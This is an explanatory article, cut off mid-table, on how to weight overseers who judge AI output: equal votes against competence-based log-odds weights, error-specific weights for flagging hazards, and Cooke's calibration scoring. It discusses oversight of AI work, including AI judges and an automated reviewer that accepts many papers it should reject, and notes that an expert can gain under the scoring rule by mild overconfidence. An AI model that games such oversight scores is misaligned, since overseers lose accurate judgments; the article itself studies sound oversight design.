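# Weighting overseers by expertise and track record versus giving each an equal vote

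## What does it mean to weight overseers?

Weighting overseers means deciding how much each person or AI model counts when several of them judge an AI system's work and disagree. An overseer is any person or machine whose judgment helps decide whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable. A panel is a group of overseers whose judgments of the same item are combined. Equal weighting counts every vote or estimate the same, while performance weighting counts overseers more or less according to their measured past performance. Forecasters and risk analysts have debated this choice for decades, and the debate now also applies to the growing amount of AI-written work that is hard to check.

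Suppose an AI system has written a mathematical proof and five reviewers must vote to accept or reject it. Four are generalists who follow the argument and find it convincing. The fifth is a specialist in the exact area and notices that one step treats a result as true everywhere when it is true only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a negligible set of exceptions. The proof fails because it needs the result to hold for the exceptions too. With equal votes, the panel accepts the broken proof four to one.

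The panel is invented, but the error comes from a real submission to First Proof, a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems and asks mathematicians to grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw as one that "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". The submission's three referees were all experts in the field, and all recommended rejection. A panel of mostly generalists might well have passed it.

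The case is harder for whoever has to settle the vote than for the reader, who knows that the specialist is right. Specialists are sometimes wrong, and agreement among four people is also some evidence.

### Who the overseers are

The most familiar overseers are people who rate the outputs of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, workers rank a model's answers. Developers merge the rankings where several workers have ranked the same answers, then train a second model to predict the rankings and use its scores to adjust the first. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares how developers pick these workers, which varies considerably. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, in work published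 the same year, did not filter workers by agreement and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well.

Other overseers are experts who review AI-written research. For First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, thirty mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written solutions, with two or three referees per solution. Ordinary peer reviewers have also reviewed such work. For *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers written entirely by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at a machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. They gave one of the AI's papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

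AI models also serve on panels, often to judge other AI models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models, each from a different company, decided by majority vote whether an AI reviewer had found an error planted in a paper. They were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions and split two to one in the other 6.5%. A unanimous panel gives the same verdict under any set of weights, so the choice of weights could have mattered in only about 265 of these decisions.

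Organisers use panels because overseers miss different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran a set of AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. This is a good argument for having several reviewers but a weaker one for letting them vote, because the 93 includes errors that only one system caught, which a majority vote would have thrown out. Acting on every reported error would mean acting on false alarms too, which Litvak did not measure. Developers who let AI judges vote have a different reason. They expect models from different companies to have different quirks that a majority vote should cancel out, which works only to the extent that the quirks differ.

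### Rules for combining judgments

A weighted vote works as follows. Count each "accept" as +1 and each "reject" as −1, multiply each vote by that overseer's weight, and add up:

$$S = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n$$

The panel accepts if $S$ is above zero. With every weight at 1, the five reviewers' votes sum to 4 − 1 = 3, and the proof passes. If the generalists stay at 1 and the specialist's weight is $w$, the sum is 4 − $w$, so the specialist prevails only with a weight above 4, and the proof would still pass if the specialist's vote counted double or triple.

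Overseers can also state probabilities, and then the usual rule is a weighted average:

$$p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

Here the weights add up to 1. Say each generalist puts the chance that the proof is correct at 0.8 and the specialist puts it at 0.1, and the panel accepts anything above 0.5. The two rules then compare like this:

| Specialist's weight, as a multiple of one generalist's | Weighted vote | Weighted average |
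|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weighting) | +3, accept | 0.66, accept |
| 2 | +2, accept | 0.57, accept |
| 3.5 | +0.5, accept | 0.47, reject |
| 6 | −2, reject | 0.38, reject |
| Only the specialist counts | reject | 0.10, reject |

Averaging the overseers' confidence lets the specialist prevail at three times a generalist's weight, instead of the four times needed in a yes-or-no vote. This is because the specialist is more confident that the proof is flawed than the generalists are that it is correct, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't count that difference.

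Equal weighting, the first row of the table, is one of infinitely many ways to weight overseers. Statisticians call the weighted average an opinion pool. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace it to work by Stone in 1961 and point out that with equal weights it gives the plain crowd average that Francis Galton studied in 1907. They also found that researchers often call the equal average "unweighted", which misleadingly suggests that nobody has made a choice. Someone who picks equal weights need not believe that the overseers are equally good, since being unable to tell who is better may be reason enough.

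Choosing who gets a vote is also a form of weighting. First Proof's organisers asked each problem's authors to suggest referees, and every mathematician the organisers did not recruit had, in effect, a weight of zero. Even when the chosen experts have equal votes, influence is very unequal among all the people who might have been asked.

Reviewers with equal weights can still have their scores combined in different ways. The scores 6, 7 and 6 have a mean of 6.33 and a median of 6, and both rules treat the three reviewers alike. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI systems in legal consultation, uses the median of three AI judges to limit the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient judge. A check on 168,383 three-judge scores found that, on the two parts of the test that call for the most professional judgment, using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

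The threshold for acceptance is a separate choice from the weights, and a higher threshold gives doubters more power whatever the weights are. In First Proof's third batch, which came out in October 2026, referees' assessments led to a correctness score between −1 and 1. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

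Some panels have no formula for combining opinions. In First Proof's second batch, the editors read the referees' reports and issued a single verdict. On one solution, one referee asked for minor revisions and the other found it essentially flawless, and the editors settled on minor revisions. On another, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors rejected it. The editors chose the harsher view both times, though two cases don't establish a policy. Editors who work this way still give some opinions more influence than others, but they don't write down the weights.

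### Competence, calibration and track record

Performance weighting needs a measure of how good an overseer is. The basic measure is competence, the probability that an overseer judges an item of a given kind correctly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Qwen3-32B was right on 71.8% of the pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 64.4%, so their competence on this task was about 0.72 and 0.64. When independent judges vote on a yes-or-no question, the best weights can be calculated from competence figures like these, using the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a judge's competence.

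The words "of a given kind" matter because a model's accuracy can differ even between similar sets of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.3% on those pairs, behind Qwen3-32B. On a second collection of sentence pairs, with the same question and the same three answers, it scored 84.2%, the highest of the nine models. An organiser who had set the weights using the first collection would have favoured the wrong model on the second. Both tests counted an answer as right if it matched the label that most of 100 human annotators had picked, so the AI judges were scored against the result of an equal vote among humans.

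A single figure for competence can also hide which way an overseer errs. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer, which combines five AI-written reviews of a paper into one decision, and compared its decisions with those of a real conference. The average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers was 69%. The same average was 66% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment, in which separate groups reviewed the same papers. The automated reviewer accepted 45% of the papers it should have rejected, while the humans accepted 17%. It rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, while the humans rejected 52%. This difference matters a great deal if a panel is meant to keep bad work out.

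Calibration is how closely an overseer's stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. An overseer who rates 50 different outputs "80% likely to be acceptable" is well calibrated at that level if 40 of them prove acceptable, and overconfident if only 30 do. An overseer can be well calibrated without being competent. If 60% of all outputs are acceptable, an overseer who answers "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell good outputs from bad.

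A track record is an overseer's past judgments on items whose correct answers later became known. It is often weak evidence of competence. An overseer who judged 16 of 20 such items correctly has a score of 0.8, but a standard 95% interval for their underlying competence runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. With 160 correct out of 200, the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.85. Giving the overseer with the shorter record twice the weight of a colleague who got 14 of 20 right would be rash.

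Organisers can sometimes avoid waiting for answers to emerge by setting test questions whose answers they already know. Litvak's planted errors are such questions, and they give each AI reviewer a record of 100 items at once. Skill at finding planted errors may not carry over to real ones, and Litvak says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

### Expertise on paper and expertise in practice

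The specialist among the five reviewers counts as one because of credentials such as a degree, publications and a reputation in the field. Most panels of human experts are chosen by their credentials. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI models grade university-level proofs, recruited 48 evaluators with at least some doctoral-level training and matched them to problems in the areas where they had published. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. These are sensible precautions, but a publication list does not show how often someone spots a false step in another person's proof.

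Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, use "expert" in the other sense, to mean the group members whose opinions are more often correct or contain the smallest errors. They cite studies that found a substantial gap between people's actual expertise and how much expertise others see in them. Credentials can also come from the wrong field. Martini and Sprenger note that several prominent climate sceptics had earned their standing as experts outside climate science.

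Measured performance also has weaknesses. OpenAI's 75% screen measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so a rater who was right where the researchers were wrong would have lost marks. Records can also be hard to compare. Martini and Sprenger imagine an economist and a political scientist who each forecast China's growth over the next fifty years. The economist has a good record on economic indicators, and the political scientist has one on geopolitical events. Which record is more relevant depends on whether economics or geopolitics will do more to shape those fifty years, which is part of what they are trying to forecast.

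### Accuracy and legitimacy

People judge a combining rule by its accuracy, or how often the panel's verdict is correct, and by its legitimacy, or whether those subject to a decision have reason to accept the procedure that produced it, regardless of whether the decision is correct. Martini and Sprenger make a similar distinction between epistemic and social standards. Their social standards include whether the group took every opinion into account, whether all its members can accept the result, and whether everyone consented to the procedure.

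The epistemic and social standards can conflict sharply, as they do for the five reviewers. The specialist needs a weight above 4 to win the vote, but that weight also lets the specialist outvote the other four on every item, including those where the specialist is wrong. Martini and Sprenger give the example of a dictatorship, which the social standard normally rules out but the epistemic standard may allow if the dictator is by far the most competent member.

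Few people would mind unequal weights when a panel is checking whether a proof is correct. Unequal weights are harder to accept when the panel is deciding whether a chatbot's answer is offensive, because the people affected by the decision can fairly ask why their view counts for so little. Coyne notes that recent work on alignment aims for outputs that are legitimate as well as correct, and distinguishes raters who supply evidence from raters who have some authority to decide.

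Performance weighting also has a circularity problem. Weights have to come from items with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which overseer was right, but oversight matters most on items where no answer is known.

New mathematics is an example. After First Proof's first round, Abouzaid told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the team had learned "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results". One way around this is to treat expert agreement as the correct answer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this when it turns the second-batch referee reports into a test for automatic proof checkers, keeping only the solutions on which the referees agreed. This makes the answers cleaner, but it excludes the proofs that experts disagreed on, which are the ones where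 the weights would decide the verdict.

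## If each overseer's accuracy were known, how should votes be weighted?

If an organiser knew every overseer's competence exactly, choosing the weights would be a solved problem. The solution builds on an older result about equal votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority of mediocre judges can be far more reliable than any one of them. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions behind Condorcet's jury theorem:

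- There are two options, and exactly one is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.
- All voters have the same competence, $p$.
- Voters are independent, so learning that one is right tells you nothing about whether another is.
- A simple majority decides.

If $p$ is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, and the probability approaches certainty. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards zero. For a panel with an odd number of members, $n$, the probability is

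$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. With $p$ = 0.60, a panel of 11 is right 75% of the time, a panel of 23 is right 84%, and a panel of 101 is right 98%. In a very large panel, close to 60% of the voters will be right on any given question, so the majority will almost always be right.

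Independence is a demanding assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because voters who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistakes. The rest of this section assumes independence but no longer assumes that everyone is equally competent.

### Four generalists and a specialist

Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* gives an example structured like the panel of five reviewers. A patient must choose between two treatments, one of which will work. Four interns each have a 0.60 chance of picking the right one, and a specialist has a 0.75 chance.

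With equal votes, the patient gets the right treatment 73.4% of the time, which is worse than the 75% from following the specialist alone. The interns' votes can still help. If the patient follows the specialist unless all four interns disagree with the specialist, the choice is right 76.3% of the time, and no other rule does better.

The arithmetic is short. The chance that all four interns are right is 0.6⁴, or 0.1296, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 0.9744. The best rule succeeds when the specialist and at least one intern are right, or when the specialist is wrong and all four interns are right:

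$$0.75 \times 0.9744 + 0.25 \times 0.1296 = 0.763$$

### Deriving the weights

This rule can be derived from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the earlier example, four generalists accept a proof and one specialist rejects it. We can give these reviewers the competences of Mulligan's doctors and assume for now that each reviewer is as good at recognising correct proofs as flawed ones.

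1. Work out how strong each vote is as evidence. A generalist accepts 60% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones, so an acceptance is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 times as likely if the proof is correct. The specialist's rejection is 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as likely if the proof is flawed.
2. Start from the odds before the vote, which are 1 to 1, and multiply by the strength of each piece of evidence. Independence is what permits the multiplication. The four acceptances multiply the odds that the proof is correct by 1.5⁴, or 5.06, and the rejection divides them by 3.
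3. The result is odds of 1.69 to 1, or a 63% chance that the proof is correct. This panel should accept it, over the specialist's objection.
4. Take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. An acceptance now adds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the total and a rejection subtracts it. The proof is more likely correct than flawed if the total is above zero.

Step 4 gives a weighted vote, with each overseer's weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the overseer is right:

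$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A competence of 0.60 gets a weight of 0.41, 0.75 gets 1.10, 0.90 gets 2.20 and 0.99 gets 4.60. The logarithm can use any base, since only the ratios between weights affect the verdict.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) gives a short proof that no rule is more accurate than the log-odds rule. For any set of votes, either the overseers who accepted are right and those who rejected are wrong, or the reverse. Any rule has to choose one of these two possibilities, and the log-odds rule always chooses the more likely one.

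Several people found the rule independently. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved it in unpublished work in 1979, prompted by an example of Grofman's. Two economists, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which includes the example of a firm run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel. Grofman and colleagues included it as the last of their thirteen theorems and called it a corollary of Bayes' theorem. By the time Shapley and Grofman set out the result in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), they had learned that engineers working on pattern recognition and automata already knew the mathematics, though not as a way of running committees.

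### How much the weights gain, and who ends up deciding

In Mulligan's example, the best weights gain 2.9 percentage points over equal votes, which may seem small given how much better the specialist is than the interns. The two rules give different answers only when the specialist and one intern disagree with the other three, which happens on about 202 questions in 1,000. The specialist's side is right on 115 of these and the three interns on 86, so the 115 errors that the weights avoid are mostly offset by 86 new ones.

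The gain is much larger if the specialist is better. The table keeps the four generalists at 0.60 and varies the specialist.

| Specialist's competence | Specialist's weight, as a multiple of a generalist's | Equal votes | Specialist alone | Log-odds weights | The specialist prevails with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | two generalists |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 73.4% | 75.0% | 76.3% | one generalist |
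| 0.80 | 3.4 | 75.2% | 80.0% | 80.5% | one generalist |
| 0.90 | 5.4 | 78.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% | nobody |

When the specialist's accuracy is 0.90, the specialist outweighs all four generalists together, so the best rule is to let the specialist decide alone. This is more accurate than equal votes by over 11 percentage points. The specialist begins to outweigh the generalists at an accuracy of about 0.835, where the specialist's odds of being right reach 1.5⁴ to 1, the product of the four generalists' odds.

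When the specialist's accuracy is 0.83, four generalists who all agree can overrule the specialist, but at 0.84 their votes never matter. This shift in power barely affects accuracy. At 0.84, the specialist alone is right 84.0% of the time, and keeping the generalists' joint veto would lower that to 83.9%. Even at 0.90, the veto lowers accuracy by only one point, from 90.0% to 89.0%. An organiser who dislikes giving one member the whole decision, for the reasons of fairness and legitimacy discussed in a later section, can avoid it here with little loss of accuracy.

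The threshold also depends heavily on the generalists' accuracy. If they were right 70% of the time instead of 60%, the specialist would have to be right about 96.7% of the time before that one vote should outweigh all four of theirs. If they were right 80% of the time, the specialist would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

Shapley and Grofman distinguish an overseer's weight from their power, which also depends on who else is on the panel. The weight depends only on the overseer's own competence, so an organiser can calculate it once and use it on any panel. On a panel with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best member outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest member's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, although the other two members' weights haven't changed.

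Their main example is a panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the best members deciding alone is right 90.0% of the time, equal votes are right 87.7% of the time, and the best weights are right 92.7% of the time. Under the best weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. Giving both strong members the same weight, anywhere from 1.6 to more than 20 times that of a weak member, produces the same verdicts, so an organiser doesn't always need precise weights to get the full benefit.

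### When equal votes are best

Equal votes are optimal when all overseers are equally competent, and they stay optimal if the differences are small. For a panel with an odd number of members, all with competence above one half, a simple majority gives the same verdicts as the log-odds rule unless the strongest minority can outweigh everyone else. On a panel of five, the strongest minority is the two best members, so the two rules agree as long as those members' combined weight is no more than that of the other three. With four generalists at 0.60, this holds until the specialist's competence reaches 0.692.

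*The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (Sapir, 1998) compares the seven rules that can be best for a panel of five. If each member's competence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, equal votes are the best rule for only 2.2% of panels, and letting the most competent member decide alone is best for 19.9%. Under Sapir's own assumption of exponentially distributed competence, the figures are 1.0% and 31.2%. In both cases, the best rule for most panels lies between these two.

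These percentages show how often a rule is best but don't show by how much, so equal votes can be second best and still almost as accurate as the best rule. Grofman and colleagues reported from work in progress that the best weights don't improve substantially on a simple majority when the panel is large. Screened overseers will also tend to vary less in competence than the members of Sapir's random panels.

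Members with equal votes can also have unequal influence. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives an example in which two members are each right two times in three and a third is always right. If all three vote honestly and the majority decides, the panel is right eight times in nine. But if one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out, the third member decides, and the panel is always right. Members who share a goal and know their own limits may therefore have a reason to vote against their own judgment. The best weights remove that reason because they already discount the weaker members' votes by the right amount.

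### Overseers who are usually wrong

An overseer with a competence of one half has a weight of zero, since their votes are no better than coin tosses. The weight is negative if competence is below one half, and the panel should count the vote for the opposite side. Someone who is right 25% of the time has a weight of −1.10 and is as useful as someone who is right 75% of the time, provided the organiser knows their accuracy.

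Mulligan mentions a jury of three with competences of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70. A simple majority is right only 47% of the time. The first juror's weight is −2.20, which is larger in size than the other two weights combined (0.41 and 0.85). The best rule is therefore to do the opposite of the first juror's vote, which is right 90% of the time.

Few organisers would want to count an overseer's votes in reverse. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers reversed votes a problem in real elections and proposes weights that never fall below 1, giving up some accuracy in theory. Reversal is also risky in practice, because an overseer who finds out about it can start voting the other way. When an overseer's accuracy is well below one half, the sensible response is probably to find out why. The overseer may have misread the instructions, or the answer key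 may be wrong.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

So far each overseer has had a single level of competence, but many are better at recognizing one of the two possible answers than the other. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a physician who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a condition, and so catches most of the real cases but also wrongly diagnoses many healthy patients. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extended the rule to such overseers in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997).

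The extension gives each overseer two weights, one for each way of voting. Suppose overseers must flag hazardous outputs from an AI system. If an overseer misses a share $m$ of the hazards and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the safe outputs, the votes contribute:

$$\text{flag: } \ln\frac{1-m}{f} \qquad\qquad \text{pass: } \ln\frac{m}{1-f}$$

If a cautious overseer misses 5% of hazards and flags 30% of safe outputs, their flag adds 1.15 to the log-odds that an output is hazardous, and their pass subtracts 2.64. If a lenient overseer misses 40% of hazards and flags 2% of safe outputs, their flag adds 3.40 and their pass subtracts 0.90. The lenient overseer's flag has more weight because they rarely flag safe outputs.

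A single accuracy figure for each overseer would mislead here because it depends on the share of outputs that are hazardous. If half were hazardous, the cautious overseer would be right 82.5% of the time and the lenient one 79%, so the cautious one would get more weight and win every disagreement between them. If only 10% were hazardous, the cautious one would be right 72.5% of the time and the lenient one 94.2%, so the lenient one would win. The paired weights don't depend on that share.

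The frequency of hazards affects the threshold instead, and so do the costs of the two errors. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, gives a formula which, in this setting, tells the panel to block an output if the votes add up to more than

$$\ln\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed hazard}} - \ln\frac{\text{share hazardous}}{\text{share safe}}$$

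With 10% of outputs hazardous, the threshold is 2.20 if the two errors cost the same, 0.59 if a missed hazard costs 5 times as much as a false alarm, and −0.80 if it costs 20 times as much. The verdicts are then:

| Who flags the output | Sum of weights | Chance that it is hazardous | Equal costs | A miss costs 5 times as much | A miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.55 | 91% | block | block | block |
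| Only the lenient overseer | 0.76 | 19% | allow | block | block |
| Only the cautious overseer | 0.26 | 13% | allow | allow | block |
| Neither | −3.54 | 0.3% | allow | allow | allow |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, blocking an output takes two flags. When a miss is 20 times as bad, one flag from either overseer is enough. The weights are the same in all three columns, so people who disagree about how bad a missed hazard is can still agree on the weights and argue only about the threshold.

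Real reviewers differ in this way too. Using the error rates from Yamada and colleagues' comparison of human reviewers and an automated one, a human acceptance has a weight of 1.04 and a human rejection 0.47, while the automated reviewer's acceptance has 0.61 and its rejection 1.17. A panel with one of each should give an acceptance more weight if it comes from the human and a rejection more weight if it comes from the automated reviewer.

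### Overseers who state probabilities

Overseers who state probabilities can in effect supply their own weights. Dietrich shows that if each overseer is well calibrated and has independent information, the best rule is to add up the logarithms of their stated odds, and the organiser needs no separate competence figures. The surer an overseer is about an item, the further their stated probability is from 50% and the more influence they have on the result.

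The rule gives odds of 4⁴/9, or about 28 to 1, for the proof that four generalists rate 80% likely to be correct and the specialist rates 10%, assuming even odds at the start. That is a 97% chance that the proof is correct, compared with 66% from a plain average. The combined figure is higher than any reviewer's own because the rule treats the four generalists' ratings as separate pieces of evidence. If they all found the proof convincing for the same reason, 97% is much too high.

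## How does calibration scoring turn test questions into weights?

The log-odds rule requires a competence figure for every overseer, which organisers usually have to estimate from test questions. The best-known method of weighting experts by their answers to such questions is the classical model, which the risk researcher Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Analysts have used it to estimate volcanic hazards, sea-level rise from melting ice sheets and the burden of food-borne disease.

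The classical model mostly deals with quantities rather than yes-or-no verdicts. A test question might ask for the percentage of an AI agent's code changes last year that engineers later had to undo. Without knowing the answer, each expert gives three values: a 5% quantile (the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is lower), a 50% quantile (the median), and a 95% quantile. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 is therefore 90% sure that the figure lies between 30% and 70%. Cooke (2022) points out in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that the "expert" can also be a computer program.

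### From ranges to an accuracy score

The three values create four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should land in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Organisers typically use about ten test questions and count how many true answers fall in each interval.

Take two invented experts. The careful one gives ranges like 30, 50 and 70, and the bold one gives ranges half as wide, like 40, 50 and 60. The true answers to their ten questions fall as follows:

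| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bold expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Six of the ten answers fell outside the bold expert's 90% ranges, when only one should have. Both sets of frequencies and the formulas come from Hanea and Nane (2021), *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Calculating the score takes three steps.

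1. Measure how far the observed frequencies $s$ are from the expected frequencies $p$, using a quantity called relative information. It is zero when they match exactly and grows as they diverge. The careful expert gets 0.044 and the bold one 0.751.

$$I(s;p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

2. Multiply by twice the number of test questions, here 20. This gives 0.89 and 15.0.
3. Find the probability of getting a result at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right and the questions were independent. Under those assumptions the result roughly follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The probability is 0.83 for the careful expert and 0.0018 for the bold one.

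This last figure is a p-value, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy. A score of 0.83 means that an expert with perfectly accurate probabilities would do at least this badly 83% of the time by chance, not that the expert is right 83% of the time. With ten questions, 0.83 is the highest possible score, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer interval. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions.

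The score drops quickly once the misses mount up. These are the scores for ten questions when the answers split as evenly as possible between the high and low sides:

| Answers outside the 90% range | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.0018 |

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one got four medians exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so the four perfect guesses skewed how the true values were spread across the intervals and cut that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good, but the weights are proportional to the score, so the expert with the perfect guesses would get about half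 as much weight as the other. They also recommend at least 15 test questions, up from the original eight to ten.

### Informativeness and the final weights

An expert can be accurate and still tell the organiser very little, by giving wide ranges that anyone could have given. The classical model therefore has a second score, informativeness, which measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are. For each question, the analyst first sets an overall range of possible values. For percentages this can be 0 to 100. Otherwise it runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretched to include the true answer if necessary, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this range that interval $k$ takes up, informativeness is

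$$\text{Inf} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

The answer 30, 50 and 70 divides the range into shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and scores 0.55. The answer 40, 50 and 60 is half as wide and scores about twice as much, 1.15. The answer 15, 17 and 75 is three times as wide as the second but also scores 1.15, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's final score averages informativeness over the questions and multiplies it by statistical accuracy. Dividing by the panel's total gives the weight. If our two experts give ranges of the same width throughout, the result is:

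| | Careful expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.456 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The bold expert is twice as informative as the careful expert but gets almost no weight. To match the careful expert's weight, they would need to be about 460 times as informative, and Cooke reports that informativeness within a panel typically varies by a factor of less than 3. Accuracy varies far more. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies and found that the highest accuracy score in a study was typically 890,000 times the lowest.

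Cooke intended this dominance because he didn't want experts to make up for bad probabilities with narrow ranges. It also makes the weights depend heavily on a test that, with ten questions, can detect only large differences.

### The cutoff

The full model also drops experts whose statistical accuracy, $C$, is below a cutoff, $\alpha$:

$$w_e = \frac{C_e \times \text{Inf}_e}{\text{total for all experts who pass}} \quad \text{if } C_e \ge \alpha, \qquad w_e = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

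With a cutoff of 0.05, the careful expert gets all the weight. Analysts can fix the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that everyone passes, or optimise it by trying each expert's accuracy score as the cutoff. For each cutoff they try, they combine the experts who pass into a weighted average and score that average on the test questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cutoff that gives the average the highest product of accuracy and informativeness.

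The optimised cutoff usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In one study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every test question had accuracy scores below 0.001, yet one of them got 98.2% of the weight for being the best of a poor panel. Hanea and Nane defend dropping experts by arguing that the remaining ones often supply the same knowledge, and that the dropped experts' answers still help set the overall range for each question. Neither point addresses the concern that the top expert may have been lucky. The optimised average also has an advantage on the test questions because the analyst tuned it to them, which is why out-of-sample tests matter.

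Weights can be the same for every question (global weights) or vary by question (item weights). Item weights combine an expert's overall accuracy score with their informativeness on that question. If two experts are equally accurate and one answers 40, 50 and 60 where the other answers 30, 50 and 70, the first gets 68% of the weight on that question. The second could get more weight on the next question. This lets experts reduce their own influence on questions they know less about, provided they can tell which those are. In 74 studies, Hanea and Nane found that item weights gave a more informative average than global weights 57% of the time but a more accurate one only 21% of the time.

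### Does honesty pay?

A scoring rule is strictly proper if people can get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Cooke designed the classical model to have this property in the long run. An expert who gives ranges narrower than they believe looks more informative, but over many questions the misses accumulate and their accuracy score drops sharply. The proof depends on the cutoff because informativeness has no upper limit, so absurdly narrow ranges could otherwise, in principle, make up for a tiny accuracy score.

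Analysts could instead search for the weights that give the best combined forecast on the test questions. Cooke rejects this because the resulting weights often don't reflect how well each expert did, and because experts might change their answers to influence the result.

Over only ten questions, however, an expert can gain from mild overconfidence. Suppose the careful expert's beliefs follow a bell curve and their honest 90% range is 30 to 70. If they answer honestly every time, their accuracy score averages about 0.44. If they instead present their 80% range, roughly 34 to 66, as their 90% range, it averages about 0.36. But their informativeness rises from 0.55 to 0.76, so the expected product of the two scores rises by about 12%. Doing this wouldn't help someone whose ranges were already very narrow, because it would add proportionally less to their informativeness.

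### Other measures of accuracy

The classical model's accuracy score uses only the interval in which each correct answer falls. An answer just below an expert's 95th percentile counts the same as one just above the median. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues, including Cooke (2025), tested whether four measures that use exact positions would do better. They applied all five measures to 49 past studies with 530 experts.

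Exact positions require a full probability curve, which experts don't supply, so the researchers had to draw one through each expert's values. They tried a stepped curve, which spreads probability evenly within each interval, and a smooth one. The choice made a large difference to how many experts scored above 0.05:

| Measure | What it uses | Stepped curve | Smooth curve |
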